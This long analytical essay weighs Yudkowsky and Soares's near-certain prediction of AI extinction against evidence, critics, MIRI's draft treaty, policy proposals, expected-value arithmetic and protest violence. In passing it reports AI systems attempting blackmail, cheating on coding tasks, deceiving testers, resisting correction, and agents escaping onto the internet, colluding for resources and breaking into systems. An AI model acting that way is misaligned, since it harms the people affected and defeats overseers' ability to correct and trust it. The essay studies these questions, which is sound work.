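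Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is how the book's online supplement treats good and bad behavior. The supplement lists six kinds of trouble, including an AI that tried blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, chatbots that drove users to delusion, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". It presents these as just what a theory of alien drives predicts. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness very weak evidence about its motives, because developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behavior this way. In their example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

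The comparison isn't quite fair. If an employer had kept replacing the coworker until somebody brought cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of generosity. Developers do something similar when they reward friendly answers. People also know a great deal about coworkers in general but hardly anything about the motives of AIs.

Barnett and colleagues argue instead that the six cases show human drives, such as Hitler's, rather than alien ones. But this explanation is at least as flexible as the one it challenges. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing will usually misbehave in a way that some human has before, so almost any misconduct would fit. It is also not very comforting, since a superintelligence with Hitler's motives could be as deadly as one with alien motives.

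Collier makes the charge on historical grounds, arguing that the conclusion has stayed the same even though the technology is completely different. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's goals by hand. He still expected disaster, because the AI would rapidly improve itself and its values would change drastically in the process. Developers now grow AIs by training them, and the book treats this as a reason to expect disaster.

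Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that the book cites facts about present AI only when they support the thesis. The book mentions Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage in 2023. It doesn't mention that developers have since made such outbursts extremely rare, even though ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. Collier agrees that those fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but she objects that readers of the book wouldn't learn that the fixes exist.

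A person can keep a conclusion after the original argument for it fails, if a new argument is just as good. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if two opposite ways of building AI both made human extinction almost certain, unless the reason has nothing to do with how people build it.

### What should a theory of the end predict beforehand?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from what any superintelligence would be like, so it doesn't depend on a particular design. Collier anticipates this reply and asks why the book then spends so much time on the details of present systems. One possible answer is that those details show only that developers haven't found a way to avoid a problem that any design would face.

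Commenters on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* discuss whether such a theory has to predict anything distinctive about the time before the end. One points out that Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds fly and guessed, centuries before it happened, that people would be able to as well. Early designs copied birds' wings, which turned out to be the wrong approach, but his guess was still right.

Leonardo's claim was easier to get right than Yudkowsky's, though. "People can fly" is true if a single design works, while "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is true only if practically every design that people might use fails. Supporting the second claim takes much more knowledge of the designs. Leonardo could also observe birds flying, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

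A better defense is Yudkowsky's point that a misaligned AI has good reason to behave well until it can overpower humans, so good behavior before then can't refute the warning.

Calm can still count against it, however. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. They are about to run a test for secret plotting on a current AI, and expect the following results:

| | If superintelligence would kill everyone | If it wouldn't |
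|---|---|---|
| The test catches the AI plotting | 30% | 5% |
| The test finds nothing | 70% | 95% |

If the test catches a plot, Yudkowsky and Soares should raise their credence to about 99%. If it finds nothing, they should lower it to about 93%. They can therefore treat bad behavior as stronger evidence than good behavior, but they should still count good behavior as evidence. Ten clean results would reduce their credence to 47% if the tests were independent. A defender of the claim could reply that the tests aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to deceive testers in one test can probably deceive them in the others. That may well be true, but it depends on how well AIs can deceive testers, which researchers can measure by giving an AI a secret and trying to find it.

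### Yudkowsky's list after four years

By 2026, people could compare some of the 43 points in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* with real systems. One LessWrong reader graded the whole list that spring and agreed with most of it, but ended up with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's case. Other readers disputed several of the grades.

| Yudkowsky's point in 2022 | The reader's objection in 2026 | Replies in the comments |
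|---|---|---|
| An AI that learns useful skills will readily acquire dangerous ones | Companies spend billions training particular skills, which improve much faster than the rest | Nobody can push one skill very far without improving others, and programming is itself a dangerous skill |
| A capable AI will tend to resist correction | Today's agents accept new instructions halfway through a task | They may become harder to correct as they pursue goals more consistently |
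| Many problems will appear at once, after a sharp gain in ability | AI already does much of the work in AI research, and no such jump has come | Abilities can grow steadily while the danger appears suddenly |
| People can't check the plans of an AI that is more capable than they are | AI is better than the reader at finding security flaws, but can explain what it did | The worry is about an AI that is trying to deceive the person checking |

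The last three rows answer objections about present systems with claims about later ones. The reader's more general complaint is that the list relies mostly on phrases like "sufficiently powerful". As long as Yudkowsky doesn't say how powerful is sufficient, no existing AI can be evidence against his claim.

One of his older predictions was clearer. According to Collier, he once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. MIRI still argues that AI passes through the human range quickly, citing the board game Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. But language models, which are much closer to the general AI that MIRI fears, have not followed that pattern.

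Paul Christiano answered the list within about a week of its publication in 2022, agreeing with roughly half of it. The reader thinks his predictions have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected developers to train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and AI to speed up research by working closely with people before it could do research alone. Yudkowsky tends to answer such comparisons by saying that someone can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. That is possible, but outsiders have some reason to listen to people who have predicted the path fairly well and expect a different landing place.

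One commenter thought the reader had exaggerated the gap, and recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about when AI would excel at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to the gradual takeoff he used to expect, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

Christiano has since become more alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026, Christiano wanted developers to pause until alignment and security were much better. He has compared the chance of a takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can, to a coin flip. A reader who trusts Christiano's record over Yudkowsky's therefore has reason to doubt the 99% figure, but still has reason to be frightened.

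### The trouble of 2026

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues summarized the year's incidents, in which AI agents escaped onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and broke into other companies' systems. They add that OpenAI was slow to disclose what had happened, and that the public learned only in August how serious it was.

These events are hard to reconcile with the belief that AI is just a tool with no goals of its own. They also weaken an argument Barnett and colleagues made the year before, that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Their examples were flattery and cheating on tasks. By that standard, AI agents gathering resources and breaking into other people's computers are now among the most plausible risks.

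The incidents give much less clear support for near-certainty over a moderate probability. People who put the risk at 20% also expect agents to seek resources, and were no more surprised than Yudkowsky. The two groups disagree mostly about whether humanity can learn enough from early failures to avoid a fatal one, and the incidents offer evidence for both sides. People found the agents, investigated them and published reports, which is how learning from failure is supposed to work. But when a company delays telling the public about an escape, Soares's low opinion of institutions looks more reasonable.

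The record of ordinary chatbots is more encouraging. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and fixed them one by one. No single breakthrough in alignment was necessary. This is evidence that gradual improvement works on systems that can't yet defeat their makers. One commenter on the 2022 list objected that assurance is now getting weaker, since Anthropic has expressed less confidence in its newer models than in older ones in its published assessments. The commenter also noted that some of the company's checks work only because its models aren't yet good enough to hide what they are doing.

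In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a longtime LessWrong reader recalls finding Yudkowsky's list intellectually convincing in 2022, though the danger never felt real. The writer gradually came to prefer more moderate views and found the 2025 book underwhelming. The agents of 2026 made the danger feel real. But a danger can feel more real without having become more likely, and this writer had already accepted the argument once without the feeling.

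In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports a similar change, from a published p(doom) of 3.38% about a year earlier to 17.42%. The two decimal places imply far more precision than anyone has, but the size of the increase is informative. The odds rose about sixfold, so Robins should think the year's evidence was about six times as likely to appear if doom is coming as if it isn't.

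Evidence of that strength would look quite different to someone who began near certainty:

| | Credence before | After a year this bad | After a year equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | 3.4% | 17% | 0.6% |
| A claimant | 95% | 99% | 76% |

People who are nearly certain that AI will cause human extinction can hardly raise their estimate after a bad year, but they should lower it a great deal after a good one. It would be easier to believe that they respond to evidence if they said what a good year would look like.

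### What would change their minds?

Yudkowsky has done this at least once. In September 2022 he posted a question on the prediction site Manifold about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI. He asked whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand some useful pattern inside a language model, one whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. One commenter on the list recalls that he traded the probability down to 25%. This is a proper forecast, with a date, though the commenter notes that a "no" would be ambiguous, because researchers might have failed to understand the models or the models might contain nothing so novel.

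Even a clear "yes" might not change his mind much. According to a comment under Collier's review, the book calls interpretability researchers heroes but warns that being able to see an AI's bad intentions isn't the same as knowing how to build an AI without them. That distinction is sensible, and it means a useful test has to cover control as well as understanding.

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they worked hard to fill *AI 2027* with falsifiable predictions. When they graded it, they calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other changes in the speed of research. Nobody has written a comparable list for alignment. *Consider chilling out in 2028* at least proposed a date for reconsidering doom, provided the situation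 still felt much as it did in June 2025, but Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define that precisely and asked readers for suggestions. After the events of 2026, hardly anyone is likely to think the condition holds.

The critics could make predictions too. Barnett and colleagues argue that training shapes an AI much more precisely than evolution shaped humans, because training adjusts every connection in the network, whereas evolution could adjust only genes. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest. The child will almost certainly come to condemn it too. If they are right, an AI's values should hold up in situations its developers never prepared it for. They could say now how often an AI that behaves well in tests would have to behave badly when it thinks nobody is watching for them to give up this view.

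A more promising method is for a sceptic and a worried forecaster to search for questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought the two groups together for this purpose. A good question is one that will have an answer fairly soon, and whose answer would bring the two people closer. For example, one team of researchers could secretly train bad goals into a number of highly capable AIs, and a second team could try to find and remove them without being fooled. A claimant and a sceptic might write down these figures beforehand:

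| | Claimant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second team succeeds by 2028 | 10% | 60% |
| Risk of extinction, if someone builds superintelligence | 95% | 5% |
| The same risk, if the team succeeds | 70% | 2% |
| The same risk, if the team fails | 98% | 9.5% |

The figures are invented, but each person's are consistent, since the last two rows average to their starting risk. The two estimates start 90 percentage points apart. Success would reduce the gap to 68 points and failure to about 88, so no one should expect a single experiment to settle the argument. But success would lower the claimant's estimate well below near-certainty.

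Some claimants might write 95% in all three rows because they think nothing people learn from weaker AIs applies to a superintelligence. But then the failures of alignment research can't support their confidence either. Yet Harms, who defends the book, gives years of such failures as the main reason its authors are so sure.

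## What do near-certain claims ask people to do?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence everywhere, by force if a country refuses. By the autumn of 2026, many people with much lower estimates of the risk of extinction were also asking governments to slow AI down, and some wanted to ban superintelligence outright. Critics often assume, though, that only someone nearly certain of extinction could ask for as much as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

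### A worldwide halt

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign. He explained in TIME magazine that the letter asked for too little, since making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He wrote that governments would have to:

- stop all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for armies;
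- shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use for training;
- cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods improve;
- track every advanced AI chip that anyone sells;
- be willing to bomb a data center if a country outside the agreement builds one.

The last demand attracted the most criticism. Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. Two days later he added a note explaining that governments should destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The correction is fair, but the demand is still extreme because it accepts some risk of nuclear war.

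Yudkowsky didn't expect any government to agree. He wrote that he expected everyone to die and was describing what it would take to survive. He started from the prediction and worked out what would be enough to prevent extinction, whereas campaigners usually ask for something they might get.

### The draft treaty

MIRI has since turned the article's demands into legal language. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The institute's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), wrote a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The main limits are on the number of arithmetical operations used in training and the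 number of chips, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia model.

| Activity | Proposed limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training without inspectors | 10²² operations | |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ operations | |
| Any training at all | 10²⁴ operations | GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ |
| Chips outside monitored sites | the equivalent of 16 H100s | a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, costing about $500,000 |

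Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model with even a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4. The limit on chips is meant to make secret training too slow. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations for a new model. They could reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model in about ten weeks, which suggests that this limit would be harder to enforce. The book puts the clearly safe number of chips at half the treaty's figure.

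The draft would also restrict research, including work on more efficient chips and on training methods that need much less computing power. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the signatories could impose sanctions, appeal to the United Nations Security Council and, as a last resort, attack the facility. They would have to keep the attack narrow, explain it publicly and stop once the work stopped. These rules are more careful than the TIME article, but they share its most controversial feature, which is that they would allow force against a country that never signed.

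### What people with moderate credences want

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post spread widely in September 2026, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the two companies were intent on beating each other and weren't acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private.

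Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this warning spread when so many similar ones hadn't. Part of the reason may be that Coxon was hard to dismiss as someone promoting the technology. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer gained anything by making its technology sound powerful. Senior colleagues who still worked there, including Hubinger, also publicly agreed with him. But although his warning reached more people than any before it, he said that AI *could* kill everyone, not that it almost certainly would.

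In June 2026 Marina Favaro, Anthropic's head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, called for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow down, new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

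In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the statement for its vagueness, because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether the time to act has come. Soares, whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, was glad that the statement existed but thought phrases like "emerging risks" obscured the danger. He would have preferred it to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

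Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, signed the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and asks for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, along with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to its own work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with what his own staff had asked for in June.

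Others with no stated p(doom) have asked for a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence in the usual sense. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

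People can support a ban on superintelligence without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two supporters of the bill who work at AI companies. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but many of them have not supported anything so strict, and President Trump has resisted much milder rules.

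| Proposal | Main demand | Would AI development stop now? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's TIME article | A worldwide halt, with airstrikes if necessary | Yes, indefinitely |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Limits on training, chips and research | Yes, above the limits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI | Yes, in the United States |
| Amodei's proposals | Testing, inspection and a speed limit | No, but it would slow down |
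| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for a future slowdown | No |

### How sure would someone have to be?

Simple arithmetic shows how much of this depends on near-certainty. Suppose extinction would cost 100 units of whatever people value. A measure that removes a fraction *r* of the risk is worth its cost *C* if:

p(doom) × r × 100 > C

If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, a halt that halves the risk but causes a loss of 2 units, through delayed medicine and lost income, would be worthwhile if p(doom) is above 4%. At 4%, halving the risk prevents an expected loss of 2 units, which equals the loss from the halt. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey, at 5%, would narrowly favor it.

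If enforcing the halt by threatening to bomb data centers creates a one in three chance of a war that does 30 units of harm, enforcement adds 10 units of expected harm. This brings the halt's total expected harm to 12 units and raises the threshold to 24%. The table shows the results for other values.

| Expected harm from war | If the halt removes half the risk | If the halt removes a tenth of the risk |
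|---|---|---|
| 0 | worth it above 4% | worth it above 20% |
| 10 | worth it above 24% | never worth it |
| 30 | worth it above 64% | never worth it |
| 46 | worth it above 96% | never worth it |

Only the measures in the last row require near-certainty of extinction to justify them, because they would do almost as much harm as they prevent. MIRI intends its treaty to do far less harm, and hopes that inspections and sanctions will make war unnecessary. If they do, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could sign it.

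A higher credence mostly raises the risk of war a person should accept. Someone at 20% should accept up to 8 units of expected harm, or about a one in four chance of the war that would do 30 units of harm. Someone at 99% should accept up to 47.5 units, so they should go ahead even if the war is certain. On these figures, Yudkowsky's statement that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a nuclear exchange makes sense at his level of confidence but not at 20%. An alarmed commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the TIME article on a forum for effective altruists, said that a prominent member's call for pre-emptive strikes should make people take seriously the case against naive utilitarianism, which can recommend crazy-sounding acts.

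The figures are invented, and some people would choose very different ones. Anyone who cares about all the generations that might live after us should think extinction far worse than a war that humanity survives. They should count the war as less than 30 units, which would lower the thresholds. But nobody knows whether a halt would remove half the risk. If it removed only a tenth, the enforced halt wouldn't be worth it even to someone certain of doom. People who argue about the treaty could often make more progress by discussing whether it would work than by comparing their estimates of p(doom).

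Permanent bans need a separate calculation, because they also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do. If a good outcome would be as good as extinction would be bad, a perfectly effective permanent ban is justified only when the chance of extinction is above 50%. Hans Jonas, who thought nobody may gamble with humanity's existence whatever the possible gain, would have rejected this calculation, and Cerón Uribe seems to reject it too. MIRI's treaty avoids most of the problem by allowing superintelligence once people know how to build it safely.

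Soares doesn't think the case for stopping needs near-certainty either. In his reply to "Pacing the Frontier", he described experts as divided over whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilization or a more than 90% chance. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

### Could a careful developer win the race instead?

Many people who take the risk seriously work at AI companies because they think a careful developer should get there first. In Amodei's version of this argument, the danger depends on how people build AI, and a leading company with good safety practices can push its rivals to copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

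Whether it makes sense to help a careful developer win depends heavily on the probability of doom. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first. If the careful developer's AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and the careless one's has a 35% chance, the average risk is 20%. Making sure that the careful developer wins would reduce the risk to 5% and save 15 units. The halt in the earlier example would save 10 units and lose at least 2, so someone who puts the risk at 20% could reasonably prefer to help the careful developer.

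Now suppose the average risk is 95%. The careless developer's risk can't be above 100%, so the careful developer's can't be below 90%. Helping the careful developer would save at most 5 units, while the halt would save 47.5. At an average of 99%, helping would save at most one unit. Someone who makes the near-certain claim would therefore expect a careful company to be only slightly less likely to cause extinction than a careless one, and would expect both sides to lose if democracies and dictatorships competed to build superintelligence.

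Amodei accepts the logic. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So his disagreement with Yudkowsky about policy follows largely from their disagreement about the risk. Near-certainty matters more to the case for a careful AI company than to the case for a treaty, because people who see a moderate chance of extinction can support both, while people who are nearly certain of it can support only the treaty. If the near-certain prediction is wrong, their advice could do harm by persuading the most careful researchers to leave the companies that will build superintelligence anyway.

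### Is a prediction a command?

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz distrusts all predictions. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of the podcast The Maybe, she calls a prediction "a command disguised as a description". She argues that descriptions report facts, and facts belong to the past and the present, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. People also usually predict for a purpose. For example, someone who says it will rain in a couple of hours may mean that they don't want to go for a walk.

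Powerful people can use predictions to their advantage. If a technology executive says that AI will do your job next year, and your employer believes it, the employer may buy the product and reorganize the company around it. The prediction then comes true because people acted on it. Véliz would rather people prepared for several possible futures than tried to predict one.

This describes much advertising well, but it fits the near-certain claim poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares openly tell people to stop. If everyone obeyed, extinction wouldn't happen, so their prediction can't fulfill itself as the executive's can. Dupuy describes the opposite problem, in which heeding a warning makes its prediction false. The criticism applies better to their further expectation that somebody will build superintelligence unless governments intervene, since companies give the same reason for racing.

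A command, such as an order to evacuate before a hurricane, can also rest on excellent evidence. Véliz's argument gives listeners a reason to ask who benefits if they believe a prediction, but they still have to examine the evidence. Her advice to prepare sounds much like "Pacing the Frontier", whose signers wanted to be able to slow down but didn't claim to know that they would need to.

Listeners hear more than a description when the speaker is helping to build the thing that might kill them. After Hubinger confirmed that he put the risk above 10%, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied with a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had meant the estimate as a warning, but people don't usually warn others about a danger that their own employer is creating and that they could stop helping to create.

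### The fear of emergency powers

Governments in an emergency often take powers they would never get in normal times, and they don't always give them back. An emergency that threatens everyone on Earth and has no end date could justify almost any power, and some people fear such powers more than they fear AI.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, puts the fear in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he argued that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. He said frightened people would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety" and stopped science. The Washington Post reported that Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure. Thiel had been an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

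The problem doesn't depend on belief in the Antichrist, because any authority able to prevent superintelligence everywhere would be very powerful. Under MIRI's draft, the agency's director could immediately tighten the limits on computing for thirty days without the governing council's approval. Anyone who broke the limits on training without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they were actually doing. The agency would normally keep the results of its tests on new models secret.

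The power might also have to grow. MIRI notes that better algorithms and hardware will make dangerous AI cheaper to train. If such progress continued in secret and halved the necessary computing power every year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one H100 after four years. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would reach those after six or seven years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and civil libertarians are likely to object most to the restrictions on research.

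The draft does contain checks: it limits inspections, protects whistleblowers, calls for a review every three years and lets countries leave with a year's notice. The longer version also requires the United States and China to agree on the council's main decisions, which would make it hard for either to use the agency against the other. That requirement would offer less protection to someone both governments wanted to silence.

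Thiel argues that the remedy could be dangerous, which doesn't make extinction from AI less likely. In the earlier calculation, that danger adds to the expected harm from a treaty. If a treaty brought a 10% chance of a lasting tyranny worth 50 units of loss, it would add 5 units, and the threshold for the peaceful halt would rise from 4% to 14%. Someone who thinks tyranny is more likely than that would need a higher credence in extinction to support the halt, but a company or government that controlled a superintelligence could also be a tyranny. Douthat made a related point to Thiel, that Thiel's own companies build surveillance and military technology that an Antichrist might find useful.

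Yudkowsky and MIRI reply that they are proposing ordinary politics. In a note added to the TIME article, Yudkowsky points out that every law is backed by force, since people who break one can go to jail and the police may shoot them if they resist. He thinks writers should admit this, and that critics who called his treaty "violence" punished him for being honest. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI gives a precedent for nearly every article, from the inspections in the chemical weapons convention to the 1946 American law that made nuclear research secret. It also cites the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a case where governments prohibited a technology in advance. MIRI reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked for concrete legislation, and it has compiled Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI.

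Most of the draft is ordinary arms control. The exception is the use of force against countries that never signed, which Yudkowsky concedes is extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Another difference is that arms control has usually dealt with weapons that everybody agreed were dangerous. The negotiators of the nuclear treaties had all seen pictures of Hiroshima, but nobody can show a government what a superintelligence does.

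### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

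The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect didn't appear in the third and largest experiment. The distraction argument therefore looks weak, though the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and governments might be easier to distract than the participants were.

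A second worry is that frightening people makes them give up. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants, from experiments on frightening messages run since 1962. The messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who saw one above about 61% of the comparison group. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said they had found "no identifiable circumstances" in which the messages backfired (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015).

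The messages worked better when they described a severe danger that was very likely to harm the audience, which suggests that near-certainty might help. But they also worked better when they told people something effective they could do. Most of the experiments concerned risks such as smoking or disease, where a person can stop smoking or have a test, but nobody can sign a treaty on their own. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious without telling them what to do. Yudkowsky does say what to do in his article, but adds that he doesn't expect it to happen. A reader who believes him on both points will see a very severe danger and very little hope of escaping it.

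Neither study compared a warning that AI might kill everyone with a warning that it almost certainly will. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines but not the level of certainty. Field's experiment, in which a vivid account of AI's near future had little effect on machine learning researchers, didn't vary certainty either. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the same argument with a stated risk of 10%, 50% or 99%, including a realistic way to help in half of the versions, and then asking participants to write to a politician. About 1,600 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited several times that many. Until somebody runs this test, claims that near-certainty motivates people to act, or that it makes them despair, are guesses.

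Polls suggest that people will support strict measures without expecting AI to kill them, though they can't fill the gap. In a YouGov poll of June 2025, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter calling for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults. In that survey, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, while only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and few people will say in a survey that they want something unsafe. Both polls came before the events of 2026, which probably increased concern about extinction and support for restrictions.

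### Hunger strikes and threats

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month, demanding that the company stop. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted its head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors agreed to stop too. Although a hunger strike is an extreme form of protest, this request was rather moderate, and someone with a p(doom) of 10% could have made it. Journalists covered the strikes, but neither company met the strikers' demands.

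In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside their offices after a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI had apparently threatened to hurt them. Stop AI said he had assaulted one of its members, and that it had expelled him and warned the police and OpenAI. It repeated its commitment to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a young man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about the danger of extinction from AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause by legal means, condemned the attack.

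Two cases can't show that near-certain predictions cause violence. A great many people have heard such predictions, and almost all of them have done nothing illegal. Still, the belief that a few named people are about to kill everyone probably affects at least some people who are already unstable or angry.

Yudkowsky rejected such attacks long before these cases. In his note to the TIME article, he distinguishes lawful force, which a treaty would use in ways everyone knows in advance, from unlawful force. He also warns that critics who call his treaty violence may encourage actual terrorism by blurring this distinction.

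The earlier arithmetic gives even someone certain of doom another reason not to carry out attacks. Companies would replace an executive or rebuild an office within months. If an attack removed a thousandth of one percent of the risk, it would save at most a thousandth of a unit, and it would lose far more by discrediting everyone who wants a treaty. But this argument depends on the attacker judging the effects correctly, and desperate people are bad at that. Someone who puts extinction at 99% has only their morals and their judgment of what works to hold them back, while someone at 20% can also reason that humanity will probably survive if they do nothing.

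## Does likeness to apocalyptic religion count against the claim?

Many critics of near-certain doom point out that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and that the new predictions sound like the old ones. These critics don't dispute the steps of the argument for doom. Scholars of religion have documented the likeness since at least 2008, but most of them don't say that it makes the warnings false. The people who do say so are mainly essayists and journalists.

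### Prophetic memory

In *Prophetic memory* (2026), the media scholar Lagerkvist, the biblical scholar Scheuer and the philosopher Coeckelbergh argue that prominent speakers on AI re-enact the role of the Hebrew prophets, mostly without knowing it. Such a speaker appears in a time of crisis, claims to see what is coming, warns of disaster and points to a way out. Audiences in a culture shaped by the Bible recognize the role and grant the speaker authority.

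Lagerkvist and colleagues discuss Yudkowsky only briefly. They quote what he told the Guardian about how much time humanity has left, and his warning in TIME that "if we go ahead on this everyone will die". Some of the most apocalyptic words in the passage, such as "Matrix hellscape", are the Guardian reporter's, and Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge that he and Yudkowsky created the story together. They consider the historian Yuval Noah Harari perhaps the clearest doomer of all, and compare his warning that AI might turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" to Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light.

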